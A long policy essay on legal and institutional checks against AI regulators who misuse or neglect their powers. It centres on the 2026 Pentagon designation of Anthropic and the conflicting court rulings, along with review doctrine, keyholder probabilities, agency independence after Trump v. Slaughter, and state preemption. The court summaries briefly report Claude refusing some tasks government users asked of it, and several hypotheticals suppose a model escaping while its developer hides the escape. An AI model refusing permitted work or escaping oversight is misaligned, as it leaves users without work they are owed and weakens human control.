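A review right is a legal right of someone other than the implementer to have the implementer's action or inaction examined. The hypothetical Model Safety Act, for example, lets a developer contest a suspension in federal court but leaves every other detail of review open. A review right that looks solid in a statute can be nearly useless in practice.

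Suppose the director of the AI Safety Office suspends a model for 30 days and the developer sues on the second day. If the court needs six months to rule, the suspension will expire first. The developer will therefore ask for a stay, which pauses the suspension until the court decides. Judges use a four-part test to decide whether to grant a stay, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes from an appeals court's order. They ask whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would injure the other side, and where the public interest lies.

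A strong case can fail this test, as a variant of the burden-of-proof formula shows. Let p be the chance that the order is unlawful, H the harm from leaving an unlawful order in force, and D the harm from lifting a lawful one. A judge who wanted only to minimise expected harm would grant a stay when pH > (1 − p)D. If p is 0.6, the judge would refuse whenever D was more than one and a half times H. A company with the better legal argument can therefore remain bound by the order throughout the case, especially if the government says that lives are at risk.

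Judges normally assess an agency's decision on the administrative record, meaning the documents officials had when they decided. If the developer wins, the judge usually just cancels the order, and the director can issue another with better reasons unless the Act forbids it.

The Act also gives only the developer a right to seek review. A hospital that loses its software because of a suspension can't contest it, and nobody can challenge the director's failure to order a suspension.

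### Inaction is harder to challenge

That last gap reflects American law in general. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency must choose where to spend limited resources, that a refusal to act usually coerces nobody, and that an order gives judges something definite to examine. Congress can rebut the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute. The Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency in effect abandoned its duties altogether.

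The Administrative Procedure Act also lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court read this clause narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), holding that courts can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. An environmental group had complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that Congress had told it to keep suitable for preservation as wilderness. The Court accepted that the Bureau had to achieve this result but found that it could choose how. If the law requires a decision by a certain date, a court can order the agency to decide but can't dictate the decision.

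Suppose the director leaves a report of an escaped model unread. If the Act says that the Office "may investigate" escapes, a court would probably reject a lawsuit, citing *Heckler*. If it says that the Office "shall protect the public from dangerous models", a court would probably reject the lawsuit under *Norton*. But if the director must publish a decision, with reasons, within 15 days of any escape report, a judge can order the director to publish one. A hostile director could still publish a decision to do nothing, so the Act should also let a court review the reasons.

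A formal petition can also turn an agency's inaction into a decision that a court can review. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal of a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and rejected the agency's reasons. The petitioners had filed in 1999, so this route took more than seven years.

A plaintiff also needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that a court could remedy. A suspended company has one. If people sue because they fear that an escaped model will cause a catastrophe, a court would probably find their injury too speculative, or too general because everyone shares it. A neglectful implementer is therefore much harder to challenge in court than an aggressive one, even though neglect may do more damage.

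### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

The Pentagon's March 2026 decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk has tested review against an aggressive implementer more thoroughly than any other AI case. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a person deciding.

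In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military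 could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation under two statutes on 3 March.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
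| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where the company can sue | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but instead chose a rarely used law.

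The government argued that the military could not rely on a supplier that reserved control over how its product was used. In a four-page memo, Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, which would leave a commander with the same problem whether the company acted from malice or principle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a vendor's control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

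Anthropic argued that officials were using laws meant for saboteurs to punish it for criticising them. Its lawyer said in May that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, it could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Opposite rulings on the same events

Because the two statutes send challengers to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both cases on 9 March.

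| Date (2026) | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion, but speeded up the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the Section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one |

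In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and exceeded its authority under Section 3252. She compared officials' stated fear with their actions. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had considered a law that would have treated it as essential to national defence. The day after he signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." By April, the White House was discussing joint work on Mythos.

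The administrative record did not help the government make its case. The government's entire rationale was in a memo that Michael dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael's main fear was also based on a mistake, since Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The company could have corrected the mistake if asked. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The required finding about less intrusive measures was boilerplate, which Hegseth repeated in six identical notices to congressional committees without discussing any alternative.

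The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. He added that a dispute over a current overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. He found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards. On free speech, he held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

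Part of the disagreement is over how to read the statutes. Kappler (2026), in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only to operate or control skilfully, which made a supplier's motive irrelevant. Kappler works for a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, and thinks this reading turns a protection against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law covered only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, complains that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

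The majority's reading reasonably describes what worries a military buyer, but it also covers many honest suppliers, because almost any software company enforces some limits on use. If Congress wanted to reach only covert sabotage, it could have kept the word "adversary" from the older statute. Drafters of AI laws should note how much the statute's scope depended on that word.

The courts also treated the facts differently. Judge Lin saw no articulable reason to expect sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit saw enough uncertainty to justify the exclusion. One of the refusals that worried the government happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users. In Judge Lin's account, the company promptly fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in one military operation,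 but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

The Pentagon needed only one of its two statutory grounds to hold up in court. Overlapping powers let the government keep much of a policy even after losing a case, as happened with the tariffs of 2025 and 2026.

### Nine months under the label

The April order determined most of what happened to Anthropic in the following months. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war. In the formula, the harm to the company is H and the harm from interfering is D, which the court judged far larger.

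MeriTalk reports that the label kept Anthropic's models out of defence contracts, including other companies' work for the Pentagon. Judge Lin's injunction meanwhile left Anthropic free to work with other agencies and let defence contractors use Claude for unrelated business.

The harm to Anthropic began before any court ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the government's actions, according to the Northern District of California. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then.

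Anthropic also had to wait for the Pentagon's reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it received the underlying determination only on 19 March, ten days after it sued. It had to write its petition and emergency stay request without seeing the document it was challenging.

The court heard argument on 19 May, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In early June, the Pentagon complicated the case by upholding its own designation on internal appeal. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained it should have been told sooner. The court then joined a second petition to the first and took further written arguments until 3 August, though Judge Henderson would have refused them.

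The court expedited the case, but its ruling still came 200 days after Anthropic sued. On 5 March the Pentagon had told its staff to remove Claude from their systems within 180 days, a deadline that would have passed about three weeks before the ruling. After the decision, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

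On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* predicted that the full court would probably grant it. It based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. Three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the cases the full court declined to rehear.

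Even a complete legal victory would leave Anthropic with less than it had before. Judge Lin's March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. The Pentagon could also, as she noted, enforce Hegseth's boycott quietly by not giving future contracts to companies that kept working with Anthropic, and courts would find this hard to detect.

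### Suing over an agency's neglect

Congress has tried to correct the bias against challenges to inaction, most often in environmental law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 lets any person sue a polluter directly, or sue the head of the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to perform a duty that leaves no discretion. The plaintiff must usually give 60 days' notice, and can't sue a polluter that the government is already diligently prosecuting. The suit against the polluter is the most useful part for AI law, because it doesn't depend on the agency. If the AI Safety Office ignored a developer that hid an escape, someone harmed by the escape could sue the developer.

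Congress cannot remove the need for an injury, though. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue merely because they wanted the government to follow the law. Drafters can partly get around this by giving people a right to information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court accepted that voters were injured when they could not get facts about campaign money that, on their reading of the law, an organisation had to disclose. A duty to publish escape reports could work the same way, because a researcher who asked for a report and didn't get it would have a better claim than one who merely feared the model.

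The campaign finance law behind *Akins* has an unusually strong remedy for neglect. If the Federal Election Commission dismisses a complaint, or fails to act on it within 120 days, the complainant can go to court. If the court finds the dismissal or inaction contrary to law and the Commission does not comply with its ruling within 30 days, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly. But in 2018 and 2021, panels of the D.C. Circuit refused to review dismissals in which commissioners had invoked prosecutorial discretion. An AI law that copies this clause should state that invoking discretion does not prevent review.

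State attorneys general are a second set of enforcers whom a president can't dismiss, since voters in most states elect them. California's frontier AI law of 2025 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. Congress can also let attorneys general enforce federal law, as it did in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. But under that Act, a state can't sue a company while a federal case against it is pending. A hostile federal agency could block every state by filing a weak case and prolonging it. An AI law could avoid this by letting states join the federal case or continue their own.

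Asterisk adds that most attorneys general lack the technical staff to evaluate AI products. Its proposed support network would sit in the Federal Trade Commission, which already has technologists and works with the states. According to the essay, Republicans would probably resist anything that helps regulators bring more suits, and the idea would probably need a Democratic president and a Democratic majority in at least one chamber of Congress. A statute would protect the network, but its staff would still work for an agency whose leaders the president nominates.

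### Whistleblowers and expert alerts

An outsider can rarely sue over a danger that only a company's employees know about. Many existing protections cover employees who report legal violations. An engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities in testing may have no violation to report, because few laws forbid such a model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would also protect employees who report a security vulnerability or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed.

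An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If it issued no final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue the company in federal district court. A department that wanted to protect the company could therefore delay the case for at most about six months. Asterisk acknowledges that officials could instead rush out a poorly reasoned decision before the deadline, though that would at least put their position on record. Congress could close most of this gap by also letting employees go to district court after a rejection and have the facts heard afresh.

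The bill's main limit is that the lawsuit concerns the engineer's job. A judge could order the company to compensate or rehire the engineer, but the dangerous model would keep running unless someone else acted on the information.

Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", with facts and reasons, if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to demand documents and evaluate the model. This helps if a careless Commission has not noticed the problem, but a hostile one could ignore the alert, because the Act does not require the Commission to act or to answer publicly. The Commission also selects the panel's members.

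EU law has a general remedy for failure to act, in a form that American law lacks. A member state or the European Parliament can formally call on the Commission to act, and can sue if the Commission has not defined its position within two months. But the claimant must show that the Commission had a duty to act, and the alert clause probably creates none. If the Commission had to answer each alert publicly within a month and give reasons, it could still decide whether to act, but failing to answer would be unlawful.

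### Access for outside evaluators

Courts depend on someone discovering the facts, and a few companies hold most of the facts about AI. Whistleblowers can reveal some of them, but they risk their careers by doing so. Outside evaluators with regular access to a company's models and records could look for problems before anyone had to take that risk.

The effectiveness of such evaluators depends on who controls their reports. A company that is allowed to redact a report decides what the public learns from it. The company may have good reasons, since some technical details should stay secret for safety, but outsiders can't check those reasons. The power to delay a report matters most just before a release, when criticism would be most useful to regulators and customers and most damaging to the company.

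A company can also withdraw access that it granted voluntarily. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but an AI company's later managers could decline to renew an evaluator's access after a damaging report. Legislators could prevent this by requiring access by law above a certain level of capability, letting a regulator or judge settle disputes over redactions, and capping any delay at, say, 30 days. They would also have to decide who chooses the evaluators, since a company would be tempted to pick lenient ones and a hostile government might appoint political allies.

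### Deference, delay and obstruction

The California case shows that a judge may rule against an official who invokes national security, although the D.C. Circuit did not. Both courts said they owed the government deference, but Judge Lin ruled against it because officials' emails and public statements didn't fit the danger they described. Drafters can make that comparison easier by requiring officials to record their reasons before they act, and by letting judges read classified evidence in private. They shouldn't expect too much from these measures, because Congress told judges in 1974 to decide for themselves whether the government had properly classified a requested document, and judges have usually accepted the government's account anyway.

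Delay is easier to fix, by requiring the official, rather than the company, to go to court. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an emergency order that a judge issues without hearing the other side generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The invented Act could similarly end the director's suspensions on day ten unless a judge confirmed them. Delay would then hurt the official who wanted the suspension. But a slow or confused court could let a suspension lapse even though the model really had escaped, so a drafter might limit the rule to suspensions the director chooses to impose and exempt those that follow automatically from a confirmed escape.

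Companies can also use review to obstruct faithful officials. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how litigation could defeat AI rules in the United States. They think a licensing scheme for models would probably survive a free speech challenge, but a scheme to classify AI research would face a much harder test. They also worry that administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology, and lawsuits would add to the delay. Suppose that filing a suit automatically suspended the director's order against a model that earned its developer $5 million a day. A 200-day case would then be worth $1 billion to the developer, which would have reason to sue even if its arguments were weak. An order should therefore stay in force unless a judge suspends it after a quick hearing.

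Suits against inaction can do harm too. Each one diverts staff to the subject the plaintiff chose, and a neglected agency has few staff to spare. An official can also settle with a friendly plaintiff, committing the agency to a policy that the statute allows but does not require and that a successor will find hard to undo. Limiting these suits to missed deadlines, unpublished reports and unanswered petitions would leave less to bargain over, and a judge could require public comment before approving any settlement.

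## Dividing authority among several bodies

The director of a hypothetical AI Safety Office decides alone whether to suspend a model. Courts can correct the director afterwards, but they are slow and can rarely do much about a director who does nothing. A drafter could instead require several people to agree before an order takes effect. This makes misuse harder but neglect more likely. The size of both effects depends on how many people must consent and whether they decide independently.

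### Three keyholders

Suppose three officials each hold a key to the suspension power, and each independently has a 20% chance of being bad. A bad official backs improper suspensions and blocks proper ones, while a good official does the opposite.

These figures assume that each of the three keyholders independently has a 0.2 chance of being bad. If one consent is enough, an improper suspension goes ahead if at least one keyholder is bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488. A proper suspension fails only if all three are bad, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.008. Requiring all three consents reverses these two probabilities. If the law requires two consents, either failure needs at least two bad keyholders, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 0.104.

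| Rule | Risk of misuse | Risk of blocking proper use |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Any one of three | 0.488 | 0.008 |
| Any two of three | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.488 |

A two-of-three rule roughly halves both risks compared with a single official, but only because each keyholder is more likely to be good than bad. If each were bad with probability 0.6, the two-of-three risk would be 0.648, higher than the 0.6 risk with a single official.

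The best rule also depends on which failure does more harm. Requiring three consents instead of two cuts the risk of misuse by 0.096 but raises the risk of blockage by 0.384. If occasions for proper and improper suspensions are equally common, the third consent is worthwhile only when misuse is more than four times as harmful as blockage. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks a missed escape is ten times as bad as a needless suspension should let any one keyholder act alone.

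Careless keyholders do less damage than these figures suggest. Suppose each has a 0.1 chance of signing everything and a 0.1 chance of never answering. Under a two-of-three rule, the risk of approving an improper order and the risk of blocking a proper one both fall to 0.028, because signing everything adds only to the first risk and never answering adds only to the second.

These results depend on the keyholders being independent. If one person appoints all three and chooses obedient people, the three are good or bad together, and both risks return to 0.2 however many consents the law requires. If there is an even chance that the appointer controls all three, the two-of-three risk is 0.152.

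Empty seats also change these risks. If the law requires two consents and only two keyholders are in office, both must agree, so the risk of misuse falls to 0.04 and the risk of blockage rises to 0.36. With one keyholder in office, nobody can suspend anything. A president who can empty seats can therefore disable the suspension power without persuading any remaining keyholder.

### What the Supreme Court ended in June 2026

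American drafters traditionally tried to make an agency independent by putting it under several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president could remove only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the Commission's two Democratic members without alleging such a cause, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

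The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026) that the limit on removing Federal Trade Commission members is unconstitutional, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to fire at will anyone who exercises it. The Commission exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies on behalf of the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

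The ruling left the Commission and its five seats in place. A commissioner's term still ends on a fixed date, but the commissioner is no longer guaranteed to serve until then. The majority said it was not deciding the fate of specialist courts such as the Tax Court, or defining the outer limits of executive power. It noted that some offices have no executive power, and cited a 1976 case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Justice Thomas did not join this part of the opinion.

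The Court also treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, separately. On the same day, it voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in her post while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the decision as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case, while the Congressional Research Service reads it as upholding the governors' protection from removal. An AI agency could hardly point to a history like the central bank's, so the exception is of little use to drafters.

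If Congress replaced the invented Act's director with a five-member commission that could suspend models, the president could fire all five. The members would therefore not be the independent keyholders the calculation requires, though firing them publicly would do the president some political damage. Trump has already removed every member of a bipartisan federal election body, and *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) examines the consequences.

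A board that only investigated AI accidents and published its findings would have a better claim to protection because it gave no orders. A drafter could therefore separate the investigators from the officials who issue suspensions. A hostile president could still ignore the reports but would find it harder to prevent them. It is uncertain whether courts will accept this separation, and a watchdog over American surveillance is now a partial test.

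### A board without a quorum

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a body can act. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether intelligence agencies respect people's rights, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It has been useful because its members can read classified material.

In January 2025 the board had four members. Trump pressed its three Democrats to resign and fired two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also left, and only a Republican, Beth Williams, remained. According to The Record, the board could no longer open or close projects, but its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

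LeBlanc and Felten sued in February, and in May a judge declared their removal void (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). Forty-one days later the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The dispute was still unresolved on 13 November 2026, when James urged the court to side with the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (2026). The case is an imperfect test of the idea of protected investigators because the board's statute does not expressly limit removal.

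Although it lacked a quorum, PCLOB issued its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) on 2 April 2026, as a staff report that lists Williams as the only member. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which can also pick up Americans' messages. The power was due to expire on 20 April unless Congress renewed it. The staff praised its intelligence value and warned that the FBI might now be searching the data for information about Americans too rarely.

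*Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (Nextgov, 2026) quotes civil liberties groups as saying that the single member's report was not a real board report. In 2023, by contrast, Tucker reported that the board's three Democrats wanted agencies to get court approval before reading Americans' messages, although officials in a Democratic administration opposed the idea.

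The staff may still have been right. FBI searches for Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, and it is reasonable to ask whether agents had become too cautious. The board's spokesperson pointed out that the full board had adopted the policy on staff reports in October 2024, before the firings. The policy was a sensible precaution against neglect, since it kept the staff working when the board had too few members. But it let the one remaining member preside over a report that many readers would take as the board's own view, two and a half weeks before the power was due to expire.

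A quorum clause should therefore specify which work can continue without a quorum. For example, the law could let the staff of an AI accident board keep collecting evidence and sending it to Congress, but bar them from publishing recommendations under the board's name.

The Congressional Research Service lists quorums and supermajority votes among the tools that Congress can still use after *Slaughter*. If a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, a rule that four must approve any order gives the minority a veto. However, the threshold has to be based on all seats, including vacant ones. If the rule requires four-fifths of the members in office, a president can fire the minority and get unanimous approval from the rest. If it requires four votes, firing the minority stops the commission from acting at all. That prevents misuse, but it also means a president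 who wants no AI oversight can get that result by firing the minority.

### Money that the director had to request

Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, its own source of money. Most agencies depend on an annual vote in Congress, but the Bureau's director can draw whatever amount the director considers reasonably necessary, up to a cap, from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". This protected the Bureau from a hostile Congress that might refuse to fund it. It gave less protection from a hostile director, and the Supreme Court ruled during Trump's first term that the president could fire the director at will.

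In November 2025 the Justice Department advised that Russell Vought, acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, could not lawfully ask the Federal Reserve for money because the Federal Reserve was running at a loss and so had no combined earnings. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this argument on 30 December. She held that "earnings" meant all the Federal Reserve's revenue, and called the theory an "unsupported and transparent attempt" to starve the Bureau of funding, as Fortune (2025) reported.

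Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) makes a serious case for the theory. It argues that "earnings" means profits, and that the judge's reading creates an unnecessary conflict with Congress's constitutional control of spending. But when the administration adopted the theory, a court order already barred it from shutting the Bureau down.

On 9 January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million but said he disagreed with the judge (National Law Review, *In a Retreat, CFPB Submits $145 Million Funding Request Following Court Order*, 2026). In March a California judge also ordered the Bureau to keep requesting money (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's CFPB Must Continue Requesting Fed Funds, Court Rules*, 2026), with no end date (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*, 2026). A third judge ruled the same way in September (Berry,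 *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

The funding clause worked, but the policy almost closed the Bureau, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. The clause helped because it gave judges a specific duty to enforce. The Office of Technology Assessment had no grounds to sue when Congress stopped its funding, because no such duty protected it.

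Money also doesn't guarantee that anyone does the work. In June 2026 the administration tried to cut about two-thirds of the Bureau's staff at once, and an appeals court blocked the plan, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). Congress could still lower the cap, and no court could object. It cut the cap by about 43 per cent, from $785.4 million in 2024 to $445 million, according to American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026).

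The weakness was that nothing happened until the director made a request. A drafter could fix this by requiring the Treasury to transfer a fixed sum, adjusted for inflation, to the AI Safety Office every quarter. The Act could also require the Office to keep a minimum number of technical staff, since a hostile director could otherwise leave the money unspent.

### Expertise outside the executive

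If the president can control every keyholder inside the executive branch, independent keyholders must come from outside it. Congress is an obvious candidate, but it depends on the executive and on lobbyists for much of what it knows about AI. If three keyholders read the same briefing from the Commerce Department, an error in it misleads them all, so they are not fully independent even if they dislike one another.

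The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress its own source of technical advice. Asterisk argues that restoring it, or building a modern equivalent, is among the more politically plausible ways to put AI expertise outside the executive, because it strengthens Congress as a whole instead of one party. R Street, a free-market think tank, has supported reviving the office, and Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so. Such an office could advise committees on what models can do and where to set computation thresholds, and tell them when an agency's account of a model didn't match the test results.

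Such an office could inform Congress but couldn't stop anyone itself, so it would help only if Congress had the power to block decisions. It would also depend on the annual budget vote that ended its predecessor, so its best protection would be its usefulness to members of both parties.

*Slaughter* also weakens the case for putting Asterisk's proposed support network for state attorneys general in the Federal Trade Commission, because a president can now fire the commissioners who would supervise it. The states could instead run a joint technical office and receive federal money as a fixed grant. No single official could close the office, though it would probably have trouble matching AI companies' salaries.

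### Senate consent for government AI systems

The government also uses AI, and a hostile president could use it to carry out orders that human officials might refuse. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* takes its title from the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's role in approving senior appointments. The comparison fits because a tax agency that replaced a thousand auditors with one AI system would change who applies the law far more than most new appointees do, yet the Senate votes only on the appointees.

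The Constitution gives the Senate a special role in appointing officers, but that role doesn't extend to approving AI systems. A statute that let the Senate alone block a system would look much like the one-house veto that the Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. A drafter could avoid this problem by requiring a named, Senate-confirmed official to answer for each major system. Alternatively, Congress could forbid spending on a major system until it passes a law approving that system, which is constitutionally safer but much slower.

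Presidents can also avoid Senate confirmation by using acting officials. The Senate had not confirmed Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary who ended the membership of the Cyber Safety Review Board, or Vought, an acting director, for the jobs they were doing. A consent rule for AI systems would need a limit on temporary use, or agencies could run an unapproved system indefinitely as a trial.

A developer may update a model every few weeks, but a Senate vote can take months. The Senate could hold hearings on a system's purpose, its access to data and the people who can alter its instructions, and leave routine retraining to the agency. A hostile official would then try to describe a major change as routine, so somebody outside the agency would have to check how changes are classified.

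### State laws as a second line

State laws can address federal neglect because a president doesn't appoint the people who enforce them. If federal and state enforcers each have a 20 per cent chance of ignoring a dangerous model, and their failures are independent, the chance that both ignore it is 4 per cent. But if each also has a 20 per cent chance of misusing its power, the chance that at least one does so is 36 per cent. If each of the fifty states independently had only a 5 per cent chance of passing an abusive AI law, the chance that at least one did would be 92 per cent.

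An abusive state law would affect fewer people than an abusive federal one if a company could comply in that state alone. A company that couldn't separate users by state might have to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, much as Anthropic cut off all its users in June 2026 over an order about foreigners.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, aimed at removing state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by order, because preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, needs authority from Congress. The order instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration also wants to tie federal infrastructure money to how a state regulates AI, according to Asterisk. A state that needs the money may drop a law that would have survived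 in court.

Democrats in Congress responded with the GUARDRAILS Act. Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026) sets out the Senate version, which Brian Schatz introduced on 26 March 2026 with five other Democrats. The bill would give the December order "no force or effect" and forbid agencies from spending federal money to carry it out. Don Beyer's companion bill in the House had 35 cosponsors. Neither bill sets AI standards. Both were still in committee by June, and they will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

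The spending ban is the stronger half of the bill, because an agency can often pursue a policy after the order behind it is cancelled. But the bill names only one order, so a president could issue a similar one under a different title. A ban on spending federal money to penalise states for their AI laws would be harder to evade. To become law, the bill needs the signature of the president whose order it cancels, or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

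Congress could settle the dispute by preempting state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, would preempt some of them and give part of the checking to licensed private verifiers. Any preemption makes the country more dependent on the federal implementer. A drafter could make preemption conditional, so that state laws would apply again if the federal office had no director for 90 days or stopped publishing incident reports. A hostile president could then no longer create a gap in oversight just by leaving the office empty.

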